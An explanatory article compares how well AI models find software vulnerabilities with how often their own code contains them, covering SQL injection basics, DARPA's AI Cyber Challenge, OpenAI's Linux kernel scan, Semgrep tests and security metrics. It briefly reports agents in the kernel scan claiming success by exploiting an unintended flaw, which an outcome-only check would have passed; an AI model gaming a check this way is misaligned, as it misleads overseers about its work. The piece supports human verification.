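# AI that finds software vulnerabilities and AI that introduces them: the asymmetry, and how human oversight responds

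## What the claimed asymmetry is

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have found flaws in existing programs that experts had missed for years. They also write new programs, which contain flaws too. The asymmetry is that the models appear better at finding flaws than at avoiding them in the code they write. Many people who work in security conclude that AI should do both the finding and the writing, and that people should check the results.

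### Flaws, catalogues and checks

A vulnerability is a defect in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. Here is a small one, written in the Python language. A website lets visitors look up a user by name, and the program builds its database query by joining the visitor's text onto a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
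cursor.execute(query)
```

For a visitor who types `Alice`, this works. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` changes the meaning of the command: the opening quotation mark ends the name early, the rest becomes a condition that is always true, and the database returns every user's row. This is SQL injection. The repair is short:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
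```

Now the command and the visitor's text reach the database separately, and the database treats the text as a name whatever characters it contains. Programmers call this a parameterised query. Both versions give the right answer for Alice, so both pass a test that looks up Alice. Ordinary testing can therefore miss a security flaw.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of flaw, such as SQL injection (CWE-89). A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record covers one vulnerability in one product and gives it an identifier, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same thing. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation, that CWE labels name what went wrong after the fact, while whoever is writing the code needs a rule to follow beforehand, such as "use parameterized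 queries". A single rule, such as checking input, can guard against many CWE classes, and a single class may take several rules to prevent.

In most teams, a developer writes a change to a program, a colleague reads it and approves it or sends it back (code review), and automated tests run it before release. Flaws that these checks miss come to light later, when a researcher reports them or an attacker uses them. The vendor then has to write a fix, or patch, and get customers to install it. AI models are now used in all of these stages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes development pipelines in which one model drafts the code, another reviews it and a third attacks it. Often all three models come from the same family.

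AI tools work alongside older methods such as static analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis examines code without running it, looking for suspicious patterns or data flows. It covers a lot of code, but Google (2024) noted that it has traditionally produced many false alarms and made it hard to show that an attacker could reach and exploit a problem. Static analysers are deterministic because they follow fixed rules and use no learned model. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so other people can reproduce it. Both methods take considerable expertise to set up and interpret, according to *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) places AI tools in the same progression as compiler warnings and conventional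 code analysers, one step above them.

A proof of concept is a working demonstration that an attacker can exploit a flaw. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, built one for AI-written code with an SQL injection flaw. Their query copied every record out of a test database, including a made-up credit card number. Without such a demonstration, a vulnerability reported by a tool or model is only a candidate finding, which nobody has yet confirmed. Someone then has to triage it, which means reproducing it, deciding whether it is real and judging how serious it is.

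### The argument

Spelled out, the case for the usual division of labour has more steps than people tend to state:

1. AI systems find vulnerabilities well.
2. AI systems write code that contains vulnerabilities.
3. AI does both jobs so quickly and cheaply that few organisations will give it up.
4. A reported flaw or a new piece of code needs a check before anyone relies on it, and another AI system cannot supply that check well enough.
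5. So AI should find and write, and people should verify.

Practitioners strongly support the claim that AI can find vulnerabilities. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from two foundations that support open-source software, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write that language models can find vulnerabilities, produce patches and review code at a speed and scale no human team can match. But in his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier judges AI systems "not very good" yet at patching software, an ability he ties closely to writing secure code. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, attributes AI's weakness at writing secure code to training data full of insecure code.

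The conclusion is plainest in Tech Trenches, a practitioners' newsletter, which argues that the big AI laboratories have shipped the bug-finder and everything now depends on the engineer who decides whether each machine-generated report is real. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* makes the same argument about repairs, treating a generated patch as a candidate that must be proven by other means. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) offers a procedure for regulated industries. AI agents write the code, and a fixed rule scores each task on four dimensions of risk and assigns it to one of three levels of human oversight, so that low-risk work stays fast and a person remains accountable for regulated functions.

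The claim about checking matters most here. If AI is so good at finding flaws, the obvious remedy for flawed AI-written code is to have AI check it without human review. Anyone who argues for keeping human review has to show that the AI checker misses too many of the mistakes, that it raises so many false alarms that the real flaws are hard to spot, or that part of the decision isn't technical. A list of impressive AI discoveries supports none of these points and, if anything, weakens the case for involving people.

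### Three comparisons behind one word

"The asymmetry" can mean any of three comparisons, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

The same model that writes the unsafe query above identifies the SQL injection when asked to review that query for security. Blain and Noiseux call this pattern, in which a model writes flaws that it recognises when reviewing, the generation-review asymmetry. Patir and colleagues use a related term, the knowledge-actuation gap, for models that can explain secure-coding rules but fail to turn them into secure code. The ideas overlap, but being able to state that queries need parameters is a different ability from spotting a missing parameter in a few hundred lines of code. Patir and colleagues also separate several kinds of failure that a verdict of "vulnerable" does not distinguish. A model may lack the rule, may have it but not recognise that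 it applies, or may put the right check in the wrong place.

To test for this asymmetry, an experimenter has a model write programs and uses an oracle to identify the vulnerable ones. An oracle is whatever determines whether a program is right or wrong, which can be a test, a crash, a proof or a person's judgement. The same model then reviews both the vulnerable and the safe programs. The safe ones are needed because a model that flagged every program would catch all its own flaws without recognising any of them. Let *r* be the share of its vulnerable programs that the model flags, and *f* the share of its safe ones. If *r* is well above *f*, the model recognises flaws that it failed to avoid. If the two are about equal, it is doing no better than guessing. If each vulnerable program holds one flaw, the miss rate, which is the share of flaws present that a reviewer fails to flag, is 1 − *r*.

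The vulnerability rate is the share of all generated programs in which a stated test finds at least one vulnerability. Because *r* is a share of only the vulnerable ones, the difference between the two numbers isn't meaningful. A fair experiment also has to mention security in both requests, since a model asked to "review this for security" has been warned about vulnerabilities, while a model asked to "write a function that looks up a user" has not.

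News about AI bug-finding usually covers the best results of a long search. A team runs a model on a large program many times, filters the output and publishes what remains. Studies of AI-written code, by contrast, mostly look at first drafts for ordinary tasks. Comparing the two sets the best results against typical ones, so a gap would appear even if the model were equally good at finding bugs and writing code.

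The logic of the two tasks widens that gap. Saghir (2026) points out in *The verification asymmetry* that an attacker has to establish only that a bug exists, which one example proves, while a defender has to establish that no bugs remain, which no number of examples can prove. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model handles each security-sensitive spot in a program correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it writes a program with 200 such spots and makes no mistake at any of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Now suppose the same model finds a flaw in someone else's program on only 1% of its attempts. The probability that it finds at least one in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. The model can therefore seem much better at finding flaws than at avoiding them, even though its success rate per attempt is far lower.

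On this reading, the asymmetry may come mostly from a difference in budget. Lawson (2026) comes close to this view in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, writing from a programmer's experience that finding bugs has become nearly free and that how many remain depends largely on when the team decides to stop. Fixing them is not free, and Lawson reports that agents left to review and repair code in a loop tend to add special cases until the code is a tangle. Evidence for this reading would have to include the full cost of the search, including failed runs and false leads. The best experiment would give the writing side the same budget for reviewing and redrafting, then measure the remaining gap. If the gap closed, the remedy would be to spend more on new code.

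The asymmetry may instead be relative to people, with AI better than they are at finding flaws and worse at avoiding them. LWN's *Firefox* quotes the team behind Mozilla's browser as saying they had so far found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans could find and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not. Whether AI writes less secure code than people is more contested. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, cites studies that found more security problems in AI code than in human code. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, treated it as an open question whether AI code is safer, riskier or just vulnerable in different ways. Rašić (2026), in *We're all bad at writing software*, doubts that people are a good baseline, arguing that programmers rely on type checkers, test suites and strict languages because they cannot trust themselves, and that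 they still fail.

Testing this version of the claim requires four measurements, covering how well people and AI each find vulnerabilities and how well each avoids introducing them when writing code. All four should use the same tasks, time limit and oracle for deciding what counts as a vulnerability. A study of only AI-written code provides one of these measurements. The choice of people also matters, since a model may do worse than Mozilla's best engineers but better than the average contractor.

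None of these comparisons measures how well people verify, which is their role in the argument. Verifying is a different task from finding vulnerabilities or writing code. A person who is worse than a model at both could still be a useful checker, and one who is better at both could stop being useful after reviewing a couple of hundred reports in a week.

### Who doubts it

Some of the doubts are about the evidence. Justin Cappos, a professor who helped develop the format of a US government contest for AI bug-finding systems, says in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that AI tools did better than expected at finding and patching complex flaws, but that many AI-generated bug reports amount to "a lot of junk". *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* notes that early studies of AI-written code mostly used short artificial samples or asked models to complete code that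 was already vulnerable, a set-up that tends to produce a high share of insecure programs.

Others accept the evidence but dispute the remedy. Livshits agrees that AI checkers cannot secure AI code, because a checker that finds no flaw has often just not reached the right spot. Livshits doesn't think people solve the problem either, because developers who work with AI get used to accepting every change it proposes. Livshits would rather put hard constraints on how the code is generated, so that certain flaws cannot appear. Ghanem rejects both full autonomy and a blanket rule of human oversight. Different models, deterministic tools and formal proofs can independently check for the types of fault they cover. People keep narrower duties: deciding what the specification should require, answering for the result, and stopping the system when necessary.

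The objection that the argument describes older models has some force. Blain and Noiseux, who named the generation-review asymmetry, tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. They expected more capable versions to show the same pattern, but left testing them for later work. Wheeler limits the warning about AI repairs to models as of 2026, and Aitel and Geer remark that AI will never again be as inexperienced at analysing code security as it was when they wrote. Judgements in this field date quickly, and Willison (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as saying in July that AI is clearly a useful tool, and that this may not have been clear even a year earlier.

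Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) disputed that newer models had solved the problem of insecure code, though Veracode sells security testing and so has an interest in that conclusion. By the end of October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reported slow progress, with Claude and GPT-6 in the lead. *SPLASH* (2026) partly supports both sides, finding that the strongest models write insecure code much less often than openly available ones, but that coding agents still often write it.

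Better models would affect the three comparisons differently. A model that applied everything it knew while writing would end the generation-review asymmetry. The gap between a long search and a first draft would be harder to close. In the invented example, raising the model's success at each spot from 99% to 99.9% still leaves nearly one program in five with a flaw.

Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, gives a reason for involving people that would hold even if models were highly capable. Programs, and the formal specifications that engineers write for them, never state perfectly what people want. To recognise some flaws, someone has to know what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what. For example, if a hospital's system lets a billing clerk open patients' notes, that may be a serious vulnerability or what the hospital asked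 for, and the source code alone may not show which.

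## How AI systems find vulnerabilities

The simplest way to look for vulnerabilities with a language model is to give it code and ask it to find them. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes finding an unknown flaw this way in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, using OpenAI's o3 model and no other tools. The method was unreliable. In a test on a flaw Heelan already knew about, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

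Most teams now build a pipeline around the model. The pipeline splits the search into small jobs, gives each one to a model or a conventional tool, and drops weak candidates along the way. The order of work is much the same everywhere. An invented image viewer with a flaw in how it opens files will serve as an example.

### The steps of a search

A large program holds far more code than a model can examine closely in one pass, so the pipeline has to choose where to look. It usually starts with code that an outsider can reach, which in the image viewer is the code that handles files sent by strangers. The agent in OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* first analyses the whole project and writes a threat model, a description of what the software has to protect and from whom. It then checks changes to the code against that description. Other pipelines track which code their tests have exercised and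 focus on the rest. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits set up a testing lab of this kind for OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* in less than a day, and estimated that building it by hand would have taken weeks. Another pipeline in the same project extracts the mistake behind each of a set of old CVE records and searches other programs for it.

The model then reads the selected code and forms a hypothesis. In the image viewer, the start of each file states the picture's width, and the program sets aside enough memory for a row of that width. It then copies in the whole row, however long it is. The hypothesis is that a row longer than the stated width will make the program write past the end of that memory. This is specific enough to test because it identifies the place, the input and the consequence.

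The pipeline tests a candidate finding by building a file meant to trigger the fault and opening it in a copy of the viewer on an isolated virtual machine. The copy includes a sanitiser, which stops a program when it does something forbidden, such as writing outside the memory it set aside. If the sanitiser stops the viewer at the predicted line, the candidate finding now has a file that reproduces the fault.

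The best-documented pipelines come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code and results of all seven finalists. Two teams ranked suspected vulnerabilities by a weighted vote of several tools and models before investigating them further. Several divided the testing between two agents, one to find an input that reached the suspect code and one to make that code fail. When the model's input didn't quite work, most systems passed it to a fuzzer, which could alter it at random until it caused a crash.

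One flaw can produce many crashes, so the pipeline must next remove duplicates. A system in the contest generated more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. But grouping crashes too broadly can merge separate flaws. The coarser grouping rules treated five planted flaws as one because they were in the same long function and differed only by line number.

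The last step is to rank the confirmed flaws by severity. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a machine should rank above one that crashes an image viewer when its owner opens a damaged photo. Developers have limited time, so an unranked list of a thousand flaws isn't much use to them.

### What running the program adds

Until the program crashes, the only evidence for a suspected vulnerability is a model's reading of the code, which can be fragile. Ghanem cites a study of older models in which trivial renaming reversed GPT-4's verdict about one time in six and adding unrelated library functions reversed it about one time in four, though neither edit affected the code's safety. A crash doesn't depend on the names in the code or on how persuasive the model's explanation is.

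A hypothetical example shows how much this helps. Suppose a model reports 200 candidates, of which 30 are real. A second model reviews them and passes 80% of the real flaws and 30% of the false alarms. That leaves 24 real flaws and 51 false alarms, so 32% of the remaining candidates are real. Suppose instead that the pipeline tries to reproduce the candidates, succeeding with 70% of the real ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the rest. That leaves 21 real flaws and about two false alarms, so over 90% are real. The improvement comes entirely from removing more false alarms, because the reproduction step loses nine real flaws while the second model loses six.

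A failure to reproduce a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw isn't there. One planted flaw in DARPA's contest caused a crash only on the second execution. The organisers ran each test 100 times by default, but some systems ran the test once, got no crash and discarded a correct finding. Another flaw, an arithmetic overflow, showed up only under a sanitiser other than the usual one, and only one team's system handled it.

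The contest also gave the systems 13 reports in the style of a static analyser, eight of them valid and five false. A system that relied on crashes could confirm a report by matching it to a crash, but had no way to dismiss a report as false. Two such systems were right every time they answered, but one answered only seven times and the other once. A third, from the winning team, answered eight times and wrongly matched crashes to two of the false reports. Of the systems that relied on a model's judgement, one got 10 of the 13 right and another got 9. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the methods, but the trade-off between answering often and answering reliably follows from how the methods work.

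Some flaws don't crash anything. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoice is running normally, and executing its code doesn't reveal whether its owners meant to allow that. The same is true in Saxe's case of the hospital's billing clerk.

### DARPA's contest

For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. They made most of them by hand, basing them on past vulnerabilities, so that the language models couldn't reproduce the answers from their training data. The seven finalists' systems then ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention allowed. Each team had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credits.

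Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 43, which is 68% of the planted flaws and about 80% of those found. DARPA's article in one place mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, and Ghanem repeats the error. The results slide in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower percentages for the same work, 77% found and 61% patched, because it uses DARPA's initial count of 70 planted flaws.

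DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. On its slide, this is the cost per successful submission of any kind, including a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle linking the two, though people sometimes quote it as the cost of finding a vulnerability. The seven teams spent about $359,000 altogether, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. That total also paid for patches, for finding flaws nobody had planted and for duplicated work, since the teams often found the same flaws.

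To gauge how hard the test was, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the same programs. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. They made the task easy by running the fuzzer only on the parts of each program that contained a flaw, with up to six hours on 16 processor cores for each part. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where triggering a flaw often requires a file with a complex valid structure that random changes break. The AI systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, including 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this to the language models, which could infer from the code what a valid input looked like.

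The organisers also gave the systems a harness for each scored program, a small piece of code that feeds inputs into the part under test, so the systems didn't have to work out how to run it. Of the 22 flaws beyond the fuzzer's reach, 15 came from tasks in which the system was given a recent code change and had to check whether it had introduced a problem. This is realistic, since developers review changes every day, but it is much easier than searching the whole program.

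Reliability mattered as much as clever techniques. The systems that finished second and third overall stopped working partway through the competition. The team with the second-highest score for finding flaws relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and analysis, with language models in a supporting role.

The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues, working later from the full competition database, counted 25 in ten projects. These finds are in one way more impressive, because the flaws were in software that people use. But nobody knows how many other such flaws the programs contained, so we can't calculate a detection rate as we can for the planted ones, where the systems found 54 of 63.

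### The Linux kernel scan

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a far larger search. In one run, the company's pipeline identified 948 distinct vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model usage.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how AI agents searched the Linux kernel in stages. One group of agents narrowed the kernel's 40 million lines to about 7%, keeping security-relevant code that users with few privileges can reach. A second group read that code and produced 2,308 candidate findings within 12 hours. Triage agents then tried to trigger each candidate on isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 (74.7%) in 30 hours. Later stages kept the flaws that gave an attacker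 full control and merged duplicates, which left 948.

Some of the 584 candidates that the agents couldn't reproduce may have been real vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of them (about 18) came from incorrect analysis by the model. If so, the model analyzed the code correctly far more than 74.7% of the time. But the 3% relies on OpenAI's own diagnosis of findings that its system had failed to confirm, so 74.7% is the safer figure.

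The confirmed findings also needed checking. In an early run, the agents claimed to have taken control of a machine 200 times, but human reviewers found that 20 of those attempts had used an unknown flaw other than the one they were meant to test. All 20 had taken control, so a test of the outcome alone would have passed them. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that the right flaw was responsible. Its researchers also review every finding before it goes to the kernel's developers.

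### Coding agents with a simple prompt

A year earlier, general-purpose coding agents had done much worse. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep, a company that sells code-analysis tools, tested Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4) and OpenAI's Codex (running o4-mini) on 11 large open-source Python web applications. It gave each agent a short prompt for one type of vulnerability at a time, and its researchers checked all 445 resulting reports by hand.

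Claude Code reported 46 real vulnerabilities, which made up 14% of its findings. Codex reported 21, or 18% of its findings. About 20 of the 67 were high-severity, so the agents were already useful to anyone willing to sort through the false positives.

Accuracy varied widely by type of flaw. Claude Code did best on missing permission checks, which let a user open someone else's record by changing an identifier in a request, and 22% of those reports were right. Only 2 of its 38 reports of SQL injection were right, and it often recommended parameterising queries that were already safe. Codex was right in nearly half of its reports of path traversal, a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder, but in none of its 28 reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code in a visitor's browser.

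The prompt may have made things worse. It included a claim that someone had already reported several vulnerabilities of the type in question, and a request for all of them. Taking that claim as true could lead a model to report vulnerabilities even if the application has none.

Results also varied between runs. When the researchers gave Claude Code the same prompt on the same application three times, it reported 3, then 6, then 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep attributes this to the summaries an agent has to make as it reads a whole codebase, which can lose function names and other details it needs later. Tracking systems that treat a finding's disappearance as proof of a fix can therefore mark an unfixed flaw as fixed after one scan and report it as new after the next.

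### Why the results differ

Semgrep's 14% and OpenAI's 74.7% come from tests that differed in more than the model, so the gap between them doesn't measure a year's progress in models. OpenAI's kernel scan used a newer model and a pipeline that chose where to look, and it counted a finding as reproduced only after a check by execution. It also covered a different kind of software and cost over ten thousand times as much as the $114 Semgrep spent on its main Claude Code test. In Semgrep's test, the people reading the reports did the triage that OpenAI gave to agents.

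A later test helps to separate these causes. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (June 2026) compared several set-ups on open-source projects whose flaws its researchers had already identified. Two were plain models with a carefully tuned prompt, and the others were commercial products from Anthropic and Semgrep that used Claude Opus 4.8.

| Set-up | True-positive rate | Miss rate | Model cost per real flaw |
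|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, tuned prompt | 71.4% | 87.4% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, tuned prompt | 68.8% | 90.8% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security (Opus 4.8) | 63.6% | 87.8% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Opus 4.8) | 69.4% | 56.5% | $0.62 |

Semgrep found that about 70% of the vulnerability reports from newer models with a better prompt were correct, compared with less than 20% the year before. The two tests used different projects and prompts, so the comparison is loose. But the increase is large, and Semgrep used plain models without an elaborate pipeline, so false alarms seem to have fallen largely because the models improved.

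All three set-ups that used Opus 4.8 had similar true-positive rates, but Semgrep's product found about three and a half times as many real flaws as the tuned prompt. The product uses conventional program analysis to list every place where the application accepts requests, then gives those places to the model one at a time. When the model chose where to look, it overlooked up to 90% of them. Semgrep was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution about the size of the advantage. Its explanation is plausible, though, and Anthropic's product shows that adding software around a model doesn't guarantee better coverage.

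### Estimating what a search missed

A tool can have a high true-positive rate and still miss most of the flaws in a program. If a program has 100 flaws and a tool reports ten candidates, nine of them real, its true-positive rate is 90%, but it has missed 91 flaws. If the program had only nine flaws, the same ten candidates would include all of them. The report is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing how many flaws the program contained.

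Evaluators therefore report miss rates much less often than counts of vulnerabilities found. Semgrep couldn't measure a miss rate in 2025 because it was testing real applications and had no complete list of their flaws. Evaluators can test models on known vulnerabilities instead, but the models' training data may include descriptions of them. DARPA avoided both problems by planting new flaws, though these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

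Another vendor, Endor Labs, builds its list of flaws by pooling the confirmed findings of every tool it tests and adding flaws that its researchers find by hand. A tool loses marks for each listed flaw it fails to report. The list omits any flaw that every tool and researcher missed, so the measured miss rates are too low. Endor Labs' own product also came first in its test, as Semgrep's did in Semgrep's test.

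Repeated searches give a rougher estimate of how many flaws remain, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one search finds 40 real flaws and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second search found half of the flaws found by the first, so it may have found half of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 100. Together the searches found 70, leaving about 30. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but runs of the same model aren't. Every run is likely to miss the flaws that the model has trouble recognising, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low. Semgrep's repeated runs eventually began to produce the same findings again, which could mean that few flaws were left or that the model couldn't find the rest.

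A miss rate also depends on the effort put into the search. If o3's 8% success rate on Heelan's known flaw held for independent runs, a single run would miss the flaw 92% of the time, ten runs would all miss it 43% of the time, and 100 runs would almost never all miss it. Semgrep's miss rates of around 90% are for cheap searches, and a team that spent more would presumably do better. How much better is unclear, because there is no miss rate for the kernel scan, which also left about 93% of the kernel's code unexamined.

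Past searches by people are also a poor guide to what remains. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws its Claude Mythos Preview model found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Searches by slightly older models are a poor guide too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026), the October kernel scan found more than five times as many flaws of its type as a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though developers had spent the three months between strengthening the code. The July run must therefore have found fewer than 190. Unless most of the October flaws were new, it missed several hundred.

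## How often AI-written code contains vulnerabilities

Published estimates of how often AI-written code is vulnerable range from 6% of programs to more than 90% of applications. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers asked the models to write and how they checked the code, because a study can count only the flaws its checks detect.

### How the check changes the answer

The easiest check to run is pattern matching, which searches a program's text for code known to be risky. A pattern for `eval`, a Python function that runs whatever text it receives as code, flags every program that uses it, even when the text comes from a trusted source. Static analysis can also trace how data moves through a program. Some benchmarks rely entirely on static-analysis rules. *SEEK* (2026) explains that CyberSecEval reports the share of programs in which its Insecure Code Detector finds no insecure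 practice. A program that passes may therefore still contain vulnerabilities that the detector missed.

Rule-based analysers are particularly poor at detecting that necessary code is missing. *SPLASH* ran four static analysers on AI-written programs, and the analysers reported a flaw of the relevant type in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. At those rates, the share of programs flagged would hardly depend on the share that were insecure. Most of the tasks were in Python, and analysers may do better on other code, but a low count from a static analyser is weak evidence that code is safe.

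An exploit test runs the program and checks how it behaves. For a program that stores passwords, *SPLASH* includes a test that hashes the same password twice and requires two different results, which any sound method will produce. Someone has to anticipate the likely flaw in each task and write a test for it. These tests can also be unfair. For one type of flaw, a missing limit on resource use, 98% of the tasks test a limit that the prompt never mentions.

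In a manual audit, an expert reads the code and can notice flaws that no test anticipated. Audits are slow, so some researchers now have an AI model read the code instead, but its instructions can determine the result. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) collected nine short scripts from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini and asked Claude Code to list no more than five vulnerabilities in each. It produced 45 findings, five for each script. Kahn and Hastings conclude that every script was exploitable and that the three models were about equally insecure. But since every script reached the limit of five, the counts can't show whether one has more flaws than another, and nobody tried to exploit the findings.

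The measured rate also depends on whether one counts functions or whole applications. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 applications built largely by prompting, over 90% of which had at least one vulnerability. The rate per function could still be low, because small chances of error add up over a whole application.

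### Scoring security and function together

A program can be secure because it does nothing. Researchers therefore need to know both whether a program works and whether it resists attack, and they can combine the two in several ways. Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task. Eight work, and four of those eight are secure. The remaining two crash on startup, so no attack on them succeeds.

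| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Working programs, out of all ten | 80% |
| Security rate | Secure programs, out of all ten | 60% |
| secure-pass@1 | Programs that work and are secure, out of all ten | 40% |
| secure@pass1 | Secure programs, out of the eight that work | 50% |

The "1" means that each figure estimates the chance of success for a single generated program. If *n* programs are generated for a task, and *c* of them work and *s* both work and are secure, then pass@1 is *c*/*n*, secure-pass@1 is *s*/*n* and secure@pass1 is *s*/*c*. For a single task, secure-pass@1 is pass@1 multiplied by secure@pass1. Benchmarks average each measure over many tasks.

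Now suppose the developer retrains the model to write safer code, and the only effect is that the four insecure programs also crash on starting. The security rate rises from 60% to 100%, and secure@pass1 from 50% to 100%. Secure-pass@1 stays at 40%, because four in ten programs are still both useful and safe.

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, introduced secure-pass@1 after finding a milder version of this problem. Training a model with a method called SVEN raised its security rate by about 18 points, to 71.91%, but raised its secure-pass@1 by only about three points, to 29.14%, and the model wrote fewer working programs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) tested a range of such techniques and found that nearly all failed to improve secure-pass@1.

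Averaging can distort secure@pass1 too. The formula in *SEEK* gives a task a score of zero if none of the model's programs for it work. If a model scores 80% on one task and 100% on another, and writes nothing that works for a third, its average falls from 90% to 60%, though it has written no additional insecure programs. A low secure@pass1 can therefore mean the model often writes insecure code or that it can't do some of the tasks.

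### From Copilot to current models

The best-known early figure comes from Pearce and colleagues, who found that about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable. According to Fu and colleagues, the Pearce study used 54 prompts covering 18 types of weakness. The prompts focused on situations where security flaws are likely, so the 40% is not an estimate for everyday programming.

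The figure was much lower for AI-written code that people had published. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined files found in February 2024 on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, with comments crediting an AI tool. It found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 files, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). The figure excludes AI-written code without such comments.

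Both results are dated because the models behind them are several generations old. *SPLASH*, from October 2026, uses a stricter method. It tested 11 openly available models on 899 tasks, each with one set of tests for whether the program works and another for whether it resists attack. The prompts did not mention security requirements. Depending on the model, between 24% and 60% of the working programs failed a security test.

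Two of the strongest commercial models did far better. Claude Opus 5 wrote insecure code in 6% of its working programs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8%. However, they were tested on only 80 of the tasks. The other 819 came from a different benchmark and supplied most of the open models' programs. Part of the gap could therefore come from the tasks, since the choice of task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the choice of model only 6%. *SPLASH* calls the commercial models' results directional because they rest on so few tasks.

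*SPLASH* also reports that two coding agents left 31% and 34% of their working programs insecure. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, and could take up to ten steps with tools. The gap between their rates and the 6% and 8% doesn't show that tools make a model's code less safe, because comparing the agents with Claude Opus 5 changes the model as well as the tools. The agents' rates are well within the range for open models working without tools.

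The researchers do not explain the agents' results. An agent that keeps running ordinary tests gets plenty of feedback about whether its program works and perhaps none about its security, which could make its code less safe. But it also gets more chances to notice a mistake. Settling the question would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without tools. The results on the 80 tasks do suggest that the stronger models write safer code, since they and the small agents faced the same security tests.

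Asking a model for another version of an insecure program rarely produced a secure one. For 86% of the insecure programs in *SPLASH*, every other working program that the same model wrote for the same task at the same randomness setting was also insecure. When the open models' versions differed in security, a reviewing model picked a secure program from up to six candidates 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice.

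### Veracode's tests

Veracode publishes the longest-running series of such measurements. Its announcement of the July 2026 results ends by recommending its own scanning and repair products, but the test design is at least consistent. Veracode gives models 80 tasks in four programming languages, covering four types of vulnerability. The prompts don't mention security, and the models work without the tools and reviews that a real development team would use.

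In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the average pass rate is 56%, so about 44% of the generated programs contain the flaw tested for. Of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Nearly all the programs were syntactically valid, but valid syntax doesn't mean a program works, so these results are closer to the security rate in the table than to secure-pass@1.

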